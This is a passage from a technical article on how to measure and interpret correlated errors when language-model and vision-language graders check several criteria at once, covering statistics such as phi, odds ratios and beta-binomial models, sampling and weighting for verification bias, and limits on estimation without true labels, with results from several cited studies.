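Giving each claim its own error rate removes about half of the excess over 0.47. For someone using a single checklist, only the remaining half is error correlation, which corresponds to a phi of roughly 0.03.

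The errors were also concentrated on a few claims. Only 34 of the 130 claims had any errors, whereas about 60 would have if the errors had fallen at random. Five claims account for 25 of the 85 errors, and the judge was wrong about them in more than a third of the answers. This is a good reason to rewrite those claims, but it isn't evidence of a shared blind spot, because a claim that is equally hard in every answer adds no correlation within its own checklist.

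The average phi understates the risk of missed violations, because this judge almost never errs on a claim that is present. Its errors therefore coincide almost only when both claims are missing, as they are in about 23% of pairs. Zhu's averages imply that the judge was wrong about both claims in about 0.5% of all pairs, so when both were missing it accepted both about 2.2% of the time. If its errors were independent, that rate would be 1.1%. The observed rate implies a phi of about 0.12 among missing claims. If the beta-binomial model holds, the judge would accept all of five missing claims about 0.1% of the time, almost ninety times the 0.0012% expected under independence. These figures pool all the questions, so part of the gap again comes from hard claims.

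The correlation between verdicts did not reveal any of this. The true values of the claims had an average correlation of 0.098, and the judge's verdicts had the same average to three decimal places. Scattered errors weaken the correlation between verdicts, while errors that coincide on the same answers can strengthen it. Here the two effects happened to cancel, so anyone comparing the two correlations would have concluded that the judge's errors did no harm.

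The 30 unreadable replies may matter more than the wrong verdicts. They include every answer to two of the questions, and Zhu could not determine the cause. If a system counted each one as ten wrong verdicts, the error rate would rise to 18.3% and phi to about 0.76, because a single formatting failure would affect every atom at once. A system that retries or rejects unreadable replies would avoid most of this increase.

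Zhu's study covers only one model, run once, on 13 questions. The judge gave all ten verdicts in one reply, so we can't tell whether the errors coincide because of chance slips within a reply or because some answers are hard to grade. Zhu notes that checking for sentences copied from the checklist is easier than checking facts, and expects more errors with realistic criteria.

### Criteria that rise and fall together

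Studies that compare only verdicts find much higher correlations. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (*When Judgment Becomes Noise*, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge compares each model's reply with a baseline reply. Four language models, acting as judges, scored the replies on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict, all in one pass. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues call this *factor collapse*: supposedly separate criteria behave like one.

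The true qualities are probably not this closely related, since a more complete reply is often less concise. But the study has no true answers for the criteria, so 0.93 is not an estimate of phi, and some of the correlation could come from the qualities themselves.

A halo effect could explain the rest for some judges, but not all. If one overall impression drove all five scores, they should predict the overall verdict well. The five scores left 26% of the variance in the overall verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, but about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without explicit reasoning. Whatever DeepSeek-R1-32B's five scores had in common therefore mostly didn't determine its overall verdict. Failed attempts to extract an answer could also contribute, because the researchers recorded them as "no preference".

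In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a pre-registered study of essay grading, Sunkavalli (2026) tried to remove the real correlation between scores before measuring the halo effect. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies. A many-facet Rasch model then predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between residuals (actual minus predicted scores) on different competencies.

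Halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The correlations between raw scores were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.79, which suggests that much of the raw correlation comes from essays being good or bad overall. The harshest judge scored essays 219 points lower on average than the most lenient, on a scale of 1,000, but constant severity doesn't affect this measure of halo because subtracting the same amount from every essay doesn't change a correlation.

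Correlated residuals don't necessarily mean correlated errors, however. If two competencies are closely related, a student may do better on both than their overall quality suggests, so even a perfect judge would have correlated residuals. Human raters are a useful comparison because they grade the same essays on the same criteria. Sunkavalli made this comparison twice, and the second result reversed the first.

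| Essays | Halo of the language models | Halo of trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese for the models, English for the humans (planned) | 0.15 to 0.49, mean 0.264 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on another |
| The first English set for both (added later) | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| The second English set for both (added later) | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

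Sunkavalli planned to compare the models' halo on the Portuguese essays with human halo on English ones. The models' mean exceeded the humans' pooled value by slightly more than the required margin of 0.10. When the models then scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the humans, no model showed more halo than the human with the higher halo on either set.

The same human scores showed a halo of between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model was fitted to humans alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it was fitted to humans and language models together. A likely reason is that language models greatly outnumbered humans in the second calculation, so their scores largely determined the estimate of each essay's quality. A human who rated an essay higher than the language models did would then have positive residuals on every criterion. If so, the statistic partly measures disagreement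 about the whole essay, and the language models' halo may be lower partly because the quality estimate was based mostly on their own scores. Sunkavalli regards the comparison with humans as unresolved and notes that the second calculation was commissioned only after the first result was known.

There is firmer evidence that scoring all the criteria in one reply contributes to the halo. When six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

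The audit also found that the models' leniency varied with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human total on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is regression to the mean, because an essay that a human overrates is more likely to end up in the top fifth. To check, Sunkavalli grouped English essays by one human's scores and compared the models with a second human. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth. Where the pattern is real, a judge is likely to underrate a good essay on several criteria at once, so its errors will be correlated.

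### Wrong labels and unclear criteria

Human halo also makes phi harder to measure, because the "true" answers often come from people. If an annotator likes a reply and marks every criterion as satisfied, even a perfect judge will seem to make several errors on it.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the uncertainty in labels can be. Its benchmark has 2,458 pairs of an AI agent's output and a criterion (a rubric), each with a human label for whether the output satisfies the criterion. The outputs are research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and records of coding sessions, which average 49,400. Eighteen language models judged one criterion per call. The researchers scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones.

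The best scores were 94.7% on research reports, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 89.4% on coding, by GPT-5.4. Two groups of annotators worked independently and agreed on 90.4% of the labels, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Measured against the final labels, the humans averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding, about the same as the best models, so some of the models' apparent errors could be mistakes in the labels. Wrong labels probably aren't the main cause, though, because each one would count as an error for every model that answered correctly, and the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on coding.

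Wrong labels can lower or raise the measured phi, depending on whether the label errors are independent. Suppose a judge errs on 5% of verdicts and phi between two criteria is 0.30. If 5% of the labels are also wrong, independently of each other and of the judge, the measured phi drops to 0.13. But if an annotator misreads a coding session and mislabels several criteria as a result, the measured phi can rise. If the judge is perfect, all of the measured correlation comes from label errors.

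Unclear criteria can also produce apparent errors. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria they collected because these were ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a requirement for the most up-to-date information with no date fixed. A judge and an annotator who read such a criterion differently will disagree about it on many items, but this doesn't by itself correlate errors on different criteria. Errors can correlate when several criteria contain the same unclear word. If a specification requires both the knife and the jar to be "near" the plate, a grader with a stricter idea of "near" may get both wrong in the same pictures.

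The judges in this study erred mainly in two ways: they marked criteria as met when an output met them only in part, and they rejected outputs for failing requirements that the criterion didn't contain. On coding, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too permissive. Accuracy also varied by type of criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about planning and 72.1% on criteria about tool use, so applying one average error rate to every atom would be wrong even if the errors were independent.

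Taking a majority vote over repeated calls helped, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. The judge repeats most of the remaining errors, as we would expect if some criteria are consistently hard to judge on particular outputs. Putting four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's score on coding, often by ten points or more. These results don't show how often one judge gets several criteria wrong on the same output, because the main results score each verdict separately.

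### From single predicates to finished plans

For vision-language graders, the closest evidence comes from robot planning, where one task can depend on many verdicts. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese et al., 2025) tested models in two simulated settings, a table with coloured blocks to stack and a household with objects to move. In one approach, a conventional planning program chooses the actions and a vision-language model judges whether predicates are true. The model first answers a yes-or-no question about every visible predicate, such as whether the robot is holding a bowl. It then checks the conditions for each action beforehand and the effects afterwards. If an answer differs from what the plan expects, the system queries the model about all the visible predicates again and makes a new plan.

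Averaged over five models and four versions, the method solved 46% of the block tasks and 5% of the household tasks. Merler and colleagues attribute the poor household results to compounding errors, since a single wrong value can ruin a plan. An episode can take up to 120 predicate predictions. If each were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, all 120 would be right in 30% of episodes. At 97% accuracy, all 120 would be right in only 2.6%.

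If the verdicts were independent, the success rate would be the product of their accuracies. The table gives the number of independent verdicts that would produce the observed success rate on the simple tasks when the models reason before each answer. The accuracies are averaged over the five models and all predicates, with each predicate counting equally.

| Setting | Average accuracy | Tasks solved | Equivalent number of independent verdicts |
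|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 97% | 66% | about 14 |
| Household | 68% | 12% | 5 or 6 |

A household episode probably needs more than six verdicts, since the model must describe the starting scene and then check every action. The system therefore seems to succeed more often than it would if errors were independent and every verdict had to be right. Positive error correlation could explain the higher success rate, as it did for the hundred jars, but so could several other things.

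Even when errors are independent, differences in difficulty between tasks can make the success rate higher than average accuracy would predict. Suppose every task needs 20 correct verdicts, and the model gets 99% of predicates right in half the tasks and 85% in the other half. With independent errors, it would solve 43% of the tasks, but its average accuracy of 92% would predict 19%. Differences between the five models can raise their average success rate above the prediction in the same way. If difficulty varies within a single task, the prediction is too high instead, because a product of unequal accuracies is smaller than the same power of their average.

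The planning system can also recover from some errors by asking again, and others may not affect the plan. Failed episodes may lower the measured accuracies too, because one misjudged scene can add many wrong verdicts, while a successful episode ends and adds no more. Merler and colleagues found that when a model wrongly confirms the conditions for an action, the robot can attempt the same illegal action repeatedly. The simulator rejects the action and leaves the scene unchanged, and the models run without random sampling, so asking again gives the same wrong answer. Telling the model about the earlier failure didn't help much.

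Some errors on household tasks seem to arise because the model and the simulator define a predicate differently. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right about whether an object was "reachable" in only 35% of cases on simple tasks, which is worse than guessing. Either it applied a different standard from the simulator's, or it strongly favoured one answer. Accuracy alone doesn't show which, and in either case we still don't know whether the model's errors on "reachable" coincide with its errors on "next to" or "open".

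*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) shows why it is risky to infer the quality of verdicts from planning success. In this system, a robot learns its own predicates by trying out its skills, and GPT-5 both proposes the predicates and judges them from images. In a simulated kitchen, the system solved 74% of the easy problems, which take at most 7 steps, and 40% of the hard ones, which take at most 15. A comparison system that used the simulator's own predicates, with their true values, solved 79% of the easy problems but only 22% of the hard ones. Perfect verdicts didn't guarantee a higher success rate, because success also depended on which predicates the system used and what it had learned about its skills.

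Comparing the easy and hard problems doesn't isolate the effect of errors either. If every step were equally reliable and independent, a 74% success rate over 7 steps would imply 52% over 15. The actual rate was lower, at 40%, whereas ViPlan's were higher than independence seemed to predict. With operators written by a human expert, success fell from 81% to 58%, while the same calculation gives 64%, so part of the shortfall probably comes from the problems themselves. The step counts are also upper limits, and the system could try several plans per problem, averaging 6.3 on the hard ones.

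SkillWrapper partly guards against wrong verdicts by testing each proposed predicate on all recorded attempts and discarding small groups of unusual results. This should remove scattered errors more easily than repeated ones. If GPT-5 misjudges a predicate the same way whenever the gripper hides an object, the mistake can look like a real pattern. The paper's proof that the learned model converges to the correct one assumes that GPT-5's verdicts are right.

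Simulators could measure the correlation much more directly. In ViPlan, the model answers questions about every visible predicate in the same image, and the simulator provides the true answers. Recording both sets of answers for each image would make it possible to calculate phi for every pair of predicates that appear together often enough.

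## How can error correlation be measured when true labels are available?

A simulator provides true labels automatically, but people can provide them too. The measurement requires a sample of items with a true label and a grader's verdict for every atom. Comparing the verdicts with the labels gives an *error matrix*, with one row per item and one column per atom, in which each entry records whether the verdict was right.

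### Building the error matrix

Annotators should work without seeing the grader's verdicts, which could sway them. The grader should answer for every atom, even if the deployed system stops checking a conjunction at the first atom that fails. Stopping early leaves some verdicts missing, as when doctors run a second test only after certain results on the first. Fanshawe and colleagues explain that accuracy estimates ignoring the missing results are generally biased, and that the size of the bias depends partly on how the tests depend on each other. Deciding in advance how to count unreadable replies also helps, since in Zhu's data that choice alone could move phi from 0.06 to 0.76.

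The matrix below is invented. A plain "yes" or "no" is a correct verdict, so the entries also show the true state of each kitchen.

| Picture | Stove off | Cup on counter | Edge clear | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 3 | false accept | false accept | false accept | 3 |
| 4 | no | no | no | 0 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 6 | false accept | yes | yes | 1 |
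| 7 | yes | yes | false reject | 1 |
| 8 | no | no | yes | 0 |
| 9 | false accept | false reject | yes | 2 |
| 10 | yes | no | yes | 0 |
| 11 | yes | false reject | yes | 1 |
| 12 | no | no | false accept | 1 |

The grader is wrong about each atom in 3 of the 12 pictures. If the errors were independent, the stove and cup errors would occur together in 12 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.75 pictures on average, but in the matrix they occur together in two, pictures 3 and 9. In picture 3, every requirement fails and the grader accepts them all, so a bad kitchen passes. The grader is also wrong about both the stove and the cup in picture 9, but the kitchen still correctly fails.

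Grouping the pictures by their true values separates these cases. Neither the stove nor the cup requirement holds in pictures 3, 4, 8 and 12. The grader falsely accepts each requirement once in this group, both times in picture 3, so it accepts both in a quarter of the pictures. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be a sixteenth (1/4 × 1/4). *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* makes the same comparison for two medical tests, separately for people with and without the disease. Two atoms can need four groups because each has its own true value, whereas both tests check for the same disease.

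### What each statistic measures

Several statistics summarise how errors on two atoms coincide. The table gives them for the stove and cup in the 12 pictures, and for the earlier invented example of 1,000 pictures, where each atom's error rate was 10% and both verdicts were wrong in 50.

| Statistic | Question it answers | 12 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed double errors divided by expected | How far off is the independence estimate? | 2.7 | 5 |
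| Phi | How strongly do the two error indicators vary together? | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Odds ratio | How much do the odds of one error rise when the other occurs? | 16 | 17 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | How correlated would two hidden, normally distributed difficulty scores have to be? | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The statistics disagree about which table shows more dependence. The ratio of observed to expected double errors is higher for the 1,000 pictures, phi is higher for the 12, and the odds ratios are nearly equal. Most of the disagreement comes from the error rates. If both atoms have error rate $p$, then

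$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}}=1+\phi\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

When phi is 0.3, double errors are 1.7 times as common as independence predicts at a 30% error rate, 6.7 times at 5%, and about 31 times at 1%. Even when phi looks small, assuming independence can therefore badly underestimate how often an accurate grader makes double errors.

The odds ratio compares two sets of odds. When the stove verdict is wrong in the 12 pictures, the odds of a cup error are 2 to 1. When the stove verdict is right, they are 1 to 8, so the odds ratio is 16. In general it is

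$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}},$$

where $n_{11}$ counts the items with both verdicts wrong, $n_{00}$ those with both right, and the other two those with only one wrong. If one of these counts is zero, the ratio is zero, infinite or undefined, so statisticians often add ½ to each. This correction matters a lot in small samples: it lowers the odds ratio for the 12 pictures from 16 to 9.4.

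The tetrachoric correlation, which *Identifying Pleiotropic Genes in Genome-Wide Association Studies for Multivariate Phenotypes* attributes to the statistician Karl Pearson, assumes that each verdict has a hidden continuous score and is wrong whenever that score passes a threshold. It is the correlation between two verdicts' hidden scores, which are assumed to follow a joint normal distribution. This model is convenient for simulating errors, but the estimated correlation depends heavily on the normality assumption. *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data* proves that, if the hidden scores can have any distributions, the same table of right and wrong verdicts is compatible with every hidden correlation between −1 and 1.

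### From pairs to a whole specification

For a set of $n$ atoms, the intraclass correlation $\rho$ from a beta-binomial fit summarises the whole matrix in one number. It treats the atoms as interchangeable and uses only the number of errors in each row. A quick estimate compares the variance of that number, $T$, with its value under independence:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}=1+(n-1)\rho .$$

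In the 12 pictures the two variances are 0.854 and 0.563. Their ratio is 1.52, which gives a $\rho$ of 0.26. This $\rho$ is also the average phi over the three pairs of atoms (0.56, 0.11 and 0.11), because the error rates are equal.

Survey statisticians call the quantity $1+(n-1)\rho$ the *design effect*. Dividing the number of atoms by it gives the *effective number of independent atoms*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

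which is 2.0 for the three atoms here. An average over the three is as variable as an average over two independent atoms with the same error rate. The formula uses only the average correlation, so it can hide groups of closely related atoms. The same problem arises with multiple graders: in *SynthAVE* (2026), errors from 21 judge configurations had an average correlation of 0.36, but the average was 0.53 for pairs of judges from the same model family.

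Neither $\rho$ nor a full set of pairwise figures determines how often the grader gets many atoms wrong together. Suppose three atoms each have a 10% error rate and the verdicts for each pair are both wrong in 5% of pictures, so phi is 0.44 for every pair. All three verdicts could be wrong in 5% of pictures, if every pair's double errors fall on the same pictures, or in none, if each pair's double errors fall on different pictures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives a less extreme example with three components that each succeed 60% of the time. Two joint distributions have the same individual and pairwise success rates, but all three components succeed 39.2% of the time under the first and 33.0% under the second. All three fail 20.4% of the time under the first and 26.5% under the second.

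Evaluators can count the rows with three, four or more errors and compare the counts with a statistical model's predictions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides data for such a check, although they come from nine language models answering the same question and not from one grader checking nine atoms. The models judged how one sentence relates to another on 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people. Their average error rate was 32%, and their average phi of 0.391 gives 2.18 effective judges. Kohli also calculated the effective number from the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, a method that doesn't assume equal correlations, and got 2.16.

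| Out of 1,000 items | All nine right | All nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent judges | 29 | fewer than 1 |
| 2.18 independent judges | 425 | 86 |
| Beta-binomial model with the same average error rate and phi | 288 | 47 |
| Observed | 290 | 51 |

The beta-binomial model comes very close to both counts. Using the effective number as an exponent, as if there were 2.18 independent judges, overestimates both by roughly half or more, because that number describes how much averages vary and doesn't give the chance of unanimous failure. The beta-binomial model may not fit a specification as well as it fits these judges, especially if the grader has a blind spot that covers only some of the atoms.

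### Why phi can reverse an order

Phi can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. The number of double errors can't exceed the number of errors on the more reliable atom, so if $p_A\le p_B$,

$$\phi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}}.$$

If the grader's error rate is 2% on one atom and 20% on another, phi is at most 0.29, even if every error on the first coincides with an error on the second. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, recommend the odds ratio instead because it can take any positive value whatever the two rates are. Dividing phi by its maximum is another option, although they advise caution when the rates are far apart.

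This upper limit and the earlier lower one also matter for simulations. *Designing an exploratory phase 2b platform trial in NASH*, which plans a drug trial with two yes-or-no outcomes, warns that assuming the same phi for every treatment can produce invalid probabilities for some of them. Simulating a specification with one phi for every pair of atoms could cause the same problem.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show how the upper limit can mislead a comparison. They had two AI agents handle retail and financial tasks in sequence, while ordinary code checked whether each agent had broken its rules. The first agent always ran the same model, and the second ran that model, a smaller one from the same vendor, or one from a different vendor. Each pairing completed 6,000 tasks.

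| Model of the second agent | Failure rates | Observed/expected | Phi | Phi/maximum | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39%, 37% | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 784 |
| Other model, same vendor | 39%, 51% | 1.9 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 131 |
| Other vendor | 38%, 37% | 2.4 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 107 |

Phi is higher when the second agent uses another vendor's model than when it uses a smaller model from the same vendor. The odds ratio is slightly lower, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The two measures disagree because the smaller model is weaker. It failed alone on 757 tasks, compared with 225 for the other vendor's model, and these failures lower phi without making the pair safer. When the first agent failed, the second also failed 97% of the time with the smaller model and 87% of the time with the other vendor's.

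Odds ratios can also be hard to compare across tests. In a further test with a much stronger first agent, the first agent failed only 1.7% of its tasks and the second failed 5.9%. The odds ratio was about 1,500, the highest in the study, although the models came from different vendors. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing it with the others, because the failure rates were so different and the estimate relied on the ½ correction for an empty cell.

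Phi and the odds ratio can both rise when a grader improves. In the earlier example, a blind spot makes every verdict wrong in 5% of pictures. If better prompts cut the error rate in the other pictures from 5.3% to 1%, phi between two atoms rises from 0.47 to 0.83, and the odds ratio from 20 to over 500. The chance that three verdicts are all wrong stays at about 5%, because the prompts reduce only the scattered errors. A comparison of two graders should therefore include the joint error rate as well as any measure of association.

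### Correlation that did not come from the grader

Some published correlations are between scores, though they can be mistaken for correlations between grading errors. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.74, averaging about 0.60, between scores on five criteria, such as data integrity and format. The scores are for 210 responses from three AI research agents to 70 management-consulting tasks. Putting 0.60 into the formula for the effective number would reduce the five criteria to about 1.5.

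But a former consultant, not a model, scored each response on all five of these criteria, and a second expert checked the scores. There are no separate true labels, so 0.60 is a correlation between human verdicts, and both real quality and a halo effect could contribute to it. The average also pools three agents and five types of task. Judging from the scorers' comments, one agent failed to read the supplied files in 27 of its 70 responses, which could lower several scores at once without any grading error.

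If the grader is lenient, correlations between the predicates' true values can affect even an error matrix built from true labels. Comparing errors only among items with the same true values removes this effect.

Pooling easy and hard items also creates correlation, as it did when a tenth of the pictures had glare. If a tenth of kitchen pictures in actual use also have glare, the extra double errors belong in the estimate. But if the researcher chose that share for convenience, phi partly reflects that choice. It is safer to measure each type of item separately and then combine the rates in the proportions expected in use.

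To test for this kind of pooling, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed, then shuffled each judge's errors separately among the items in each group. This preserves the judges' error rates and the differences between groups but breaks any other link between judges. Shuffling reduced the average phi from 0.391 to 0.060, so this measure of difficulty explained little of the correlation. The test doesn't rule out other kinds of difficulty, because an item can be hard for language models and easy for people. For an error matrix, the equivalent test shuffles each column separately within each type of picture.

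Pooling different specifications has a similar effect, as in Zhu's data, where some claims were hard in any answer. A variance decomposition can separate hard atoms from hard items. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, used this method to study how 16 language models rated lesson transcripts on seven aspects of teaching. They took the squared gap between each rating and a measure of how much the teacher's students had learned, then estimated how much of its variation came from the transcript, the aspect, the model, the prompt and their interactions. In an error matrix, the share of variance due to items, after allowing for differences between atoms, is the intraclass correlation. It is 26% for the 12 pictures, where the atoms contribute nothing because their error rates are equal.

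Annotators' mistakes can also create correlation, but giving the atoms of one picture to different people prevents a single misreading from affecting them all. Double errors are few, so checking each one again takes little work. The second check also needs to include a random sample of the other entries, because rechecking only the double errors can remove false ones but can't find any that the first annotator missed.

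Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) faced this uncertainty in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* when they compared several models' verdicts with human labels. On criteria with graded levels, the models agreed with one another more than with the labels. Shared errors could explain this, but Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy labels could too, as could the models all applying a standard more strictly than the human raters. Labels made by language models can instead hide shared errors, because the matrix records a correct verdict when the labelling model and the grader make the same mistake.

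### How many items to label

The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of double errors, which is small even in a fairly large sample. The table shows the expected number for one pair of atoms in 500 items.

| Error rate on each atom | Independent errors | Phi 0.1 | Phi 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 5 | 9.5 | 18.5 |

In a sample of 500 items with 5% error rates, we would expect about one double error if the errors were independent and about eight if phi were 0.3. Four or more would occur in only 4% of samples under independence, but in 97% of samples with a phi of 0.3. Five hundred items are therefore enough to detect strong dependence but not weak dependence, since a phi of 0.1 gives four or more double errors only about half the time. A sample of this size also gives only a rough estimate of phi, because eight double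 errors are compatible with any value from about 0.09 to 0.61, even if we know both error rates exactly.

A grader with 1% error rates needs a much larger sample. At a phi of 0.3, about 2,600 items would yield eight double errors on average.

Combining many pairs of atoms helps, but less than the number of pairs suggests. Ten atoms make 45 pairs, and one picture on which the grader gets all ten wrong adds a double error to every pair. A confidence interval that treated the pairs as 45 independent observations would be far too narrow. Looking for the worst pair is also risky, because at 5% error rates, one or two of the 45 pairs would probably reach four double errors by chance even if every error were independent.

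Bootstrapping by item gives an approximate confidence interval for phi or any other statistic. From 500 labelled items, a computer draws 500 rows at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the statistic. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Each row must stay whole, because drawing its entries separately would break the dependence being measured. Kohli resampled the 1,000 items 10,000 times and obtained an interval of 2.07 to 2.31 for the effective number of judges. When items belong to larger groups, whole groups can be resampled instead. Rao and Callison-Burch resampled whole submissions with all their criteria, and as a check also resampled the prompts and contexts that several submissions shared. For video frames, the natural unit to resample is the recording.

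The bootstrap fails when the sample contains no double errors, because every resample then contains none either. An exact calculation still gives an upper bound. If the true rate of double errors is $r$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent items is $(1-r)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of

$$r\le 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

If a sample of 500 items contains no double errors, the upper bound on the double-error rate is 0.6%. With 5% error rates, this limits phi to about 0.07, which is good evidence against strong dependence. With 1% error rates, the same result is compatible with a phi of up to 0.59.

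Double false accepts are harder to study because they require two atoms to fail on the same item. If each atom fails independently in a tenth of kitchens, both fail in about 5 kitchens out of 500. To get more cases, a researcher can leave the stove on and the cup on the floor, or write replies with known faults, as Zhu did. Staged items can show whether the grader misses two violations at once, but their lighting or wording may make them easier to grade than real items.

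### Items that pass on every atom

When a specification is a conjunction, a grader misses a violation only if it passes the item on every predicate. People reviewing a grader's work tend to look at the items it flagged, which include none of the missed violations.

Medical researchers call the resulting distortion *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical study of 500 patients scanned for cancer.

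| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But each biopsy after a normal scan represents ten patients, so the 5 missed cancers represent 50. Each biopsy after an abnormal scan represents 1.33 patients, so the 50 detected cancers represent about 67. The corrected detection rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

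The same weighting works for double errors. If item $i$ had probability $\pi_i$ of selection for labelling, and $E_{iA}$ and $E_{iB}$ are its two error indicators, the estimated rate is

$$\hat p_{AB}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,E_{iA}E_{iB}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose a grader has passed 2,000 of 10,000 kitchens on every atom and flagged the other 8,000. A random sample of 500 would include only about 100 of the passed kitchens. An engineer could instead label 300 passed kitchens and 200 flagged ones, with weights of 6.67 and 40. If the grader got both the stove and the cup wrong in 12 of the passed kitchens and 2 of the flagged ones, the 12 represent 80 kitchens and the 2 represent another 80, so the estimated rate is 160 in 10,000, or 1.6%. Without the weights, it would be 14 in 500, or 2.8%. The individual error rates need the same weights before they are used to calculate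 phi or an expected count, and a bootstrap should resample the passed and flagged kitchens separately.

Weighting assumes that, within each group, the choice of items to label is unrelated to their true values. If reviewers choose to label passed kitchens that look suspicious, the correction overstates the number of misses. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a version of the method that also uses clinical and imaging findings. For kitchens, the additional recorded information could be the room or the time of day.

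Weighting also can't make up for too few labelled passes. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one missed cancer instead of two among the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which a tenth had a biopsy, mostly those with high test results. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the test's overall accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time. Labelling more of the items that pass on every atom addresses this problem because the estimate is then based on more misses.

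## Can error correlation be estimated without true labels?

Error correlation cannot be estimated from verdicts alone without a further assumption, because the correlation between verdicts depends on both the correlation between the true values and the correlation between the errors. Estimating it without labels would be convenient because verdicts cost far less.

### One table of verdicts, two explanations

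Suppose a grader has checked 1,000 kitchens and nobody has labelled any of them. The counts are invented.

| | "Cup on counter": yes | "Cup on counter": no |
|---|---|---|
| "Stove off": yes | 410 | 90 |
| "Stove off": no | 90 | 410 |

Perhaps the robot always does either the whole job or none of it, so both requirements hold in 500 kitchens and both fail in the other 500. If the grader errs independently on each requirement 10% of the time, it answers yes to both in 405 of the first 500 kitchens and in 5 of the other 500. The total is 410, as in the table, and the other three counts also match.

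Or perhaps both requirements hold in 410 kitchens, both fail in 410, and only one holds in the remaining 180. The grader gets both atoms wrong in a tenth of the kitchens of each kind and makes no other errors. It marks 41 yes-yes kitchens as no-no and 41 no-no kitchens as yes-yes. It also swaps equal numbers of yes-no and no-yes kitchens, so the table again stays the same.

The error rate on each atom is 10% under both explanations, but phi is 0 under the first and 1 under the second. Of the 410 kitchens that pass, 5 are in violation if the errors are independent and 41 are if they coincide.

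To see why the table can't separate the two, write +1 for yes and −1 for no, and let $t$ be an atom's true value and $v$ the verdict. Let $u$ be +1 when the verdict is right and −1 when it is wrong, so that $v=tu$. If the errors don't depend on the true values, then

$$\mathbb E[v_Av_B]=\mathbb E[t_At_B]\;\mathbb E[u_Au_B].$$

The table gives 0.64 for the left side. The right side is 1 × 0.64 under the first explanation and 0.64 × 1 under the second. If the requirements are unrelated and each holds half the time, the first factor is zero, so the verdicts look unrelated even if the errors always coincide.

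*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a related result for several verdicts on one yes-or-no question. If the errors can depend on each other in any way, the share $\theta$ of items whose true answer is yes could be anything from 0 to 1, however many models and prompts contribute. If the verdicts have the same distribution $p$ whether the true answer is yes or no, then $(1-\theta)p+\theta p=p$ for every $\theta$, so the data fit every value of $\theta$ equally well. Assuming that true yeses get yes verdicts at least as often as true noes doesn't help, because equal rates satisfy that assumption. A valid 95% confidence interval would have to run from 0 to 1 in at least 90% of samples.

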